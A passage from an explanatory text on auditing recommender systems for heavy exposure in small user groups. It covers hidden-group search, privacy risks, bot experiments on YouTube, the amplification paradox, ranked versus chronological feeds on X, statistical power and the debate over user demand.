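A search can still find a group when the data leave out the trait that defines it, through other traits that are linked to it. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency for student finance used a scoring rule to decide whose grants to check for misuse. The rule used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Holstege and colleagues applied their clustering tool to data on more than 250,000 students, without any information on migration background. The cluster with the most high-risk scores contained more students in vocational education and more who lived near their parents. National statistics showed that these traits were more common among students with a non-European migration background. Those students had also received higher scores.

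This was a favourable case, because the tool could use the same three traits as the rule. Recommenders may respond to thousands of signals that an auditor never sees, such as how long someone pauses on a video. If no visible trait is related to the hidden one, searching through visible traits will fail however much data there is. The auditor can still detect that something is missing by comparing the mean for the worst 1% of users with the worst case that known traits explain. On platform B, the first figure is 60%, but being a fan of combat sports explains a worst case of only 9.9%. Interviews or a survey of the most exposed people might then suggest a new trait to test, as Meta's question about body image did.

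### Groups too small to describe

Describing a group precisely can identify the people in it. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) divided 523 users of a job recommender by degree, work experience and field of study. This produced 36 groups with a median size of seven, and the smallest had one member. Publishing the mean for that group would reveal one person's result to anyone who knew their education and experience.

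A minimum group size doesn't fully solve this, because readers can compare overlapping groups. Suppose a report gives an exposure rate of 12% for ten people and 7% for nine of them. The tenth person's rate must be 10 × 12% − 9 × 7% = 57%. If the category is videos about eating disorders, that could reveal an illness. The auditor could publish a broader description, such as "some new accounts", and share the exact definition only with the regulator and the company. This makes it harder for other researchers to check the finding, but it's probably worth it for a group of a few dozen people.

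### Use on recommenders so far

These methods are mostly untested for detecting heavy exposure in small groups. Much of the recent work concerns other systems. Rahul and colleagues tested language models, and *CIFA* (2026) searches for hidden groups in face analysis by combining demographic traits with context. Research on recommenders has mostly looked for people who get less useful recommendations. *Group Fairness in Recommendation Systems* (dos Santos and Comarela, 2025) used hierarchical clustering to find hidden groups of users in MovieLens and Amazon Books data. *Evaluating the Fairness of News Recommender Algorithms* (Steindl, 2024) detected communities of news readers and found that results for these communities varied considerably with the algorithm and the measure, so an auditor who tries only one measure may find the wrong group.

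Other studies avoid the search by starting with groups that someone has already defined. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, prove that a recommender that ignores group membership can keep failing some groups however long it learns. All three of their algorithms take the groups as input. G overlapping groups can have up to 2^G intersections, and learning each one separately leaves little data for the rare ones. Two of the algorithms reduce this problem by pooling data within each original group.

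Small recommender datasets also make searches unreliable. *RouteRec* (2026) used 500 labelled users to test a system that chooses a recommendation method for each user. An initial analysis suggested gains for several subgroups, but most disappeared when the researchers tested the system on users it had not trained on. One gain remained, in a group of 18 users with unusual tastes. Their share of successful recommendation lists rose from 33.3% to 37.0%, a difference equivalent to two thirds of one user.

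## Separating the recommender's part from the user's choices

When an auditor finds a small group with unusual feeds, there are three separate questions: what the group sees, how much of it the recommender causes, and whether the operator should be held responsible for it, whatever the cause. The company may mix these up by replying that these people asked for what they see.

An auditor can use company logs, panels and donated histories to find out what the group sees. To measure how much of that the recommender causes, the auditor also needs a comparison, such as what the same people would see with the ranking switched off. The auditor can't settle from data whether the operator is responsible, because that depends on what companies owe their users.

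The choice of comparison can reverse the answer about cause. Imagine someone who mostly watches street fights on a video platform.

| Viewing or feed | Share of street fights |
|---|---|
| Videos the person watches now | 60% |
| Videos they would watch if they accepted whatever the recommender offered | 30% |
| Chronological feed of the accounts they follow now | 20% |
| Chronological feed of the accounts they followed in their first week | 1% |

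The recommender's effect on the share of street fights depends on the baseline. It halves the share compared with the person's own choices, but adds 10 percentage points compared with the accounts they follow now and 29 compared with the accounts they followed in their first week.

### Bots that copy real viewers

In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues kept each AI agent's behaviour fixed and changed what the platform knew about the user. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) instead gave several automated accounts (bots) the same viewing history and then made them behave differently.

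The histories, each 120 videos long, came from 4,583 real people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers found these people in the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, which covered October 2021 to December 2022. They scored each video by its channel's political leaning, on a scale with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and counted it as far-right if it was more than two standard deviations to the right.

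For each history they used four bots, all logged in to YouTube. Every bot watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each of them. One bot then went on copying the real person for another 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations:

- one always took the first video in the sidebar, which YouTube labels "up next"
- one picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar
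- one picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

If the copying bot's videos are more partisan than another bot's, the person was choosing more partisan videos than YouTube would have given them.

A random sample would have included very few far-right viewers. Only 144 histories, from 90 people, contained heavy far-right viewing, about 1.1% of the histories with any news in them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used 93 of these and 32 centrist ones, repeated each experiment 2.6 times on average, and weighted the results to match the whole panel.

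On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did. In a regression that accounted for each person's history, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the "up next" bot, 0.016 for the random sidebar bot and 0.047 for the homepage bot. These gaps are between a fifth and three fifths of a standard deviation.

The average mostly reflects the heaviest partisan viewers, and the gap was small for centrists. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 more would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. The gap was largest for the 17 histories with the most far-right viewing and stayed about the same when the bots subscribed to those viewers' three most visited channels. An extra experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

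The researchers also checked whether YouTube overreacts when someone watches several far-right videos in a row. After such a run, people watched more partisan videos, but the bots that followed recommendations watched fewer of them than the people did. This suggests the run reflected a change in the person's interests and did not set off a feedback loop.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a centrist viewer. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 videos in the new pattern, but a small share remained on the homepage even after 90. The homepage also changed more slowly for bots that had copied 120 videos of far-right viewing than for those that had copied 30.

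This is good evidence that heavy far-right viewers on YouTube don't simply accept what they are offered. It is weaker evidence about what they would watch without a recommender, because the histories record choices made on a site full of recommendations. Applying this method to the street fight viewer would show the drop from 60% to 30%, but not where the remaining 30% came from.

Averages could also hide exceptions within the far-right group. Even if recommendations had moderated the viewing in all 17 of the heaviest histories, they could still be having the opposite effect on as many as 16% of such viewers (with 95% confidence). The researchers also note that they had no data from phones, that they ran the bots faster than real people watch, and that their results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes.

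### The amplification paradox

Test accounts that accept whatever YouTube recommends tend to get more extreme material, yet records of real browsing suggest that recommendations are not the main way people reach it. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both findings can be true of the same recommender.

The simulated platform has 600 users, ordered from left to right, and 600 items on five topics from far left to far right. Each item has a utility for each user, a number representing how much that user wants it. Centrist items appeal to many users, while far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few. The recommender uses collaborative filtering. It finds the ten users most similar to a given user and scores items by how many of those ten have consumed them, giving more weight to the most similar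 users. It offers 20 items at a time.

The simulation first builds a record of users who choose according to their utilities. It then adds a new user with one item in their history and tracks what the recommender offers them and what they pick.

When the new users picked at random, as many test accounts do, they got more and more far-left and far-right items, whatever item they had started with. For users who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose in 20 rounds from about 13%, close to the 12.5% share of far-right items in the catalogue, to about 17%.

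When the new users chose according to their utilities, those who started in the centre rarely saw or picked extreme items. Wherever they started, users on average picked extreme items no more often than they would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender. By that standard, the recommender made extreme items less common.

A small calculation shows how far offers and choices can diverge. Suppose 3 of the 20 recommended items are far-right, and a user wants each of them only a fiftieth as much as each of the other 17. Someone who picks at random takes a far-right item 15% of the time. Someone who picks in proportion to utility does so

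3 × 0.02 / (3 × 0.02 + 17) = 0.4%

of the time. The recommender learns from these choices, so it may then offer fewer far-right items.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same pattern for any niche interest, including non-political ones such as Japanese carpentry. They compare their paper to an existence proof because it shows that a simple model with one reasonable set of parameters can produce both findings, but not that YouTube works this way.

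The model is less reassuring about small groups than about typical users. A topic counts as amplified only if people consume more of it than their utilities imply, so a recommender could fill the feeds of people who badly want to see street fights without that counting as amplification. The model also assumes that utilities never change. In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, where recommendations strengthen existing leanings, a similar recommender pushes people further and further from their initial preferences.

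Choosing what to watch also matters less on a feed that plays one video after another. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran bots that rewatched and liked every video matching an assigned interest and followed its creator. Gaming videos made up 67% of what the gaming bots saw, and food videos made up 52% of what the food bots saw. TikTok usually began to favour the interest within the first 200 videos. These figures show how strongly TikTok responds to clear signals. Few people respond to videos this consistently, so the figures probably overstate how much TikTok favours a mild interest.

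Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits of this kind of loop need to model users' preferences. An auditor could do this by having test accounts accept or skip items at the rates real people do, and recording both what the accounts were offered and what they chose.

### Chronological feeds as a baseline

A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps the person's choice of accounts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared ranked and chronological feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants rated the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, without being told which were which. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility between political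 camps.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. This weakens the case that the ranking responds to demand, because it added some tweets that people said they didn't want.

Giving people what they say they want has its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person rated most highly. This feed was less angry and less hostile than the ranked feed, but hostility fell mostly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

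Milli and colleagues also point out a weakness in the baseline. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so over time the recommender influences the chronological feed too.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, Nature) reports a later experiment that measured this effect. The researchers paid X users in the United States to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The main sample was 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study both switching the ranking on and switching it off.

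People who switched the ranking on became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off had no significant effect on these views. Neither change affected which party people identified with.

This is probably because the ranking changed whom people followed. Among people who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who had switched the ranking on also had a higher share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, by 9 percentage points, or 60%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only 599 people shared their feeds at the end.

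An audit that compares today's ranked feed with today's chronological feed can therefore understate the recommender's effect. Suppose a category fills 10% of a new user's chronological feed and 15% of the ranked one, so amplification is 50%. The user then follows some of the accounts that the ranking suggested, and the category's shares rise to 14% and 16%. Amplification falls to about 14%, even though the category now fills more of both feeds.

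The finding also weakens the argument that ranking matters little. Many drew that conclusion from a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which switching the ranking off did not change people's political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change when they switched the ranking off on X, but switching it on had an effect. They can't rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed in some way, such as being more independent. But the results held when they reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits.

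The researchers also split the results by party. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the ranked one. Among Republicans and Independents, the shares were 52.4% and 54.2%. Yet the change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and Independents, and Democrats' views barely changed. An auditor who looked only for the largest change in feeds would have picked the group whose opinions changed less. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably, so the contrast in opinions is only suggestive.

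### Random insertions and models of choice

Companies can insert random items into users' feeds to get a baseline that doesn't depend on whom those users follow. The short-video app Kuaishou did this for a public dataset called KuaiRand. When a user's app requested a list of videos, the system sometimes replaced one with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583.

*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares random and ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of an ordinarily recommended video but only 13% of a randomly inserted one. Most of this gap remained when the researchers compared views of the same video. This is expected if the recommender is good at finding the right audience for each video, though Zhang and colleagues caution that the two kinds of views may also differ in timing or position in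 the list. The study was designed to check statistics about 38 content categories, so it did not compare groups of users.

An auditor could use the same kind of data to study demand. If members of a small group watch randomly inserted videos of street fights to the end and other people skip them, the group has a taste for fights that doesn't depend on the recommender picking the right fight at the right moment. Earlier recommendations could still have created that taste.

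The KuaiRand study would be a poor place to look for such a group. It included only people whose ordinary recommendations covered at least five categories, which excluded about half of the users, including anyone with a very narrow feed. The 12,472 people who remained got about 38 random videos each. A group of 1% would have about 125 members, who together would have received about 4,700 random videos. If 1% of those videos were street fights, the auditor would have 47 relevant views. That is enough for a rough estimate for a group specified in advance, but not enough to find the group's members.

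A model can also estimate how much of people's viewing is due to recommendations. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to data on two million Netflix users. They used it to explain why someone who gets a recommendation for a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. On average, the person's existing tastes accounted for 51.3% of the difference. Targeting accounted for another 41.9%, because recommendations have more effect on the people Netflix chooses to send them to. The remaining 6.8% came from the boost that a recommendation would give with any user.

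These shares depend on the assumption that differences in what Netflix recommends are effectively random once the model accounts for everything the recommender knows about a user. The researchers compared the model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles with the results of a randomised experiment and found a correlation of 0.86. But the shares are averages over titles, and the split could be very different for a group of 1% of users, which would be 20,000 people in these data.

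### Effects confined to 1% of users

Pooling all users shrinks an effect confined to 1% of them to a hundredth of its size. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the effect within that group must therefore be at least 280 times the standard error of the pooled effect. If the researchers know in advance who is in the group and compare only its members, the effect needs to be only 28 times that standard error.

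*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a video platform's 2022 experiment on its own users. The platform gave some users a ranking that late at night could boost short reminder videos by celebrities. The researchers analysed 100,000 users with this ranking and 100,000 without it, and recorded each category's share of both the recommended and the played videos. Recording both helps separate what the system offered from what people chose.

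The table uses the multiples of 280 and 28. The standard errors for the first two studies follow from the published results. The calculation for the third assumes that exposure rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Study | People compared | Members of a 1% group | Smallest detectable effect on the group, all users pooled | Smallest detectable effect, group known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
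| Milli and colleagues, ranked against chronological feed | 806 | 8 | 7 standard deviations | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues, opinions after switching the ranking on | 1,206 | 12 | 12 standard deviations | 1.2 standard deviations |
| *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, exposure rates | 200,000 | 2,000 | 6 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |

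An effect of 7 or 12 standard deviations is not realistic, so neither of the first two studies could have detected a skew confined to 1% of users in its pooled results. The last column is also optimistic for these two studies, because the calculation is unreliable with only 8 or 12 people. With 200,000 users, even the pooled comparison would detect a change much smaller than the one on platform B.

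Hosseinmardi and colleagues needed far fewer people because they deliberately included many far-right histories. This gave them enough statistical power to measure an average effect on a group of about 1%, but only for the group they had chosen.

The feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected could still be useful for studying large skews that affect few users. Before the experiment, 784 participants saved the first 100 posts from both their ranked and their chronological feeds. A group making up 1% of users would have about eight members among them, and 100 posts are enough to notice an extreme skew in one person's feed. An analyst would have to compare the two feeds person by person instead of averaging the differences across participants. The researchers have published the labels for political leaning and type of account, so outsiders could try this for those categories.

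### The dispute over user demand

Budak and colleagues argue that people see false and extremist content mainly because they want it, and that algorithms matter less. They cite an earlier study of YouTube in which 41% of views of far-right videos followed a link from another site, and note that only 0.4% of the recommendations in Chen and colleagues' data led to extremist channels. The political scientist Munger similarly argues in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful* that supply and demand explain more about politics on YouTube than its algorithm does. He thinks that someone who discovered one political YouTuber and binged the whole channel would have had much the same experience as someone who followed the recommendations.

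If this is right, there is a case for respecting these viewers' choices. Adults are entitled to watch legal videos that others dislike, and few people would give a company the role of deciding what viewers ought to want instead.

The main objection to treating demand as the user's own is that earlier recommendations may have shaped it. On X, seven weeks of ranked posts changed whom people followed, and anyone who studied the accounts afterwards would have taken those follows for free choices. The order of a list also affects choices more directly. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), replacing a neutral ranking of news with a personalised one that rewarded engagement increased clicks on extreme content by about 20%. People with more extreme views engaged more actively, which moved the items they liked up the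 list for others who shared their general leaning. So even if a recommender played no part in creating a small group's demand, it can respond to that demand by showing the material to people who had not asked for it.

The 0.4% figure is also an average over all recommendations, and nearly half of the recommendations to extremist channels went to the 3% of participants who subscribed to one. Those participants had shown that they wanted the channels, but it's less clear that they would have stayed as interested if YouTube had stopped suggesting more.

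For adults who watch political videos on YouTube, the evidence, mainly from the bot experiments, suggests that users' choices explain more of what they watch than the recommender does. There is much less evidence about teenagers, new users and apps that play one video after another. When Meta studied teenagers who felt bad about their bodies, its researchers couldn't tell whether the teenagers had looked for the posts they saw or Instagram had recommended them.

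A company can have a responsibility to act on a harmful viewing pattern without knowing whether the recommender or the user started it. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely want dieting videos, and each one they watch may leave them worse off. If the company knows this and can easily stop recommending the videos, it has a good reason to do so. The argument is weaker when the harm is uncertain, or when the viewer is an adult who subscribed to a legal channel years ago.

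Budak and colleagues also want companies held accountable for the tools, including subscriptions and payments, that let producers of harmful content reach and profit from their audience, even when users seek that content out.
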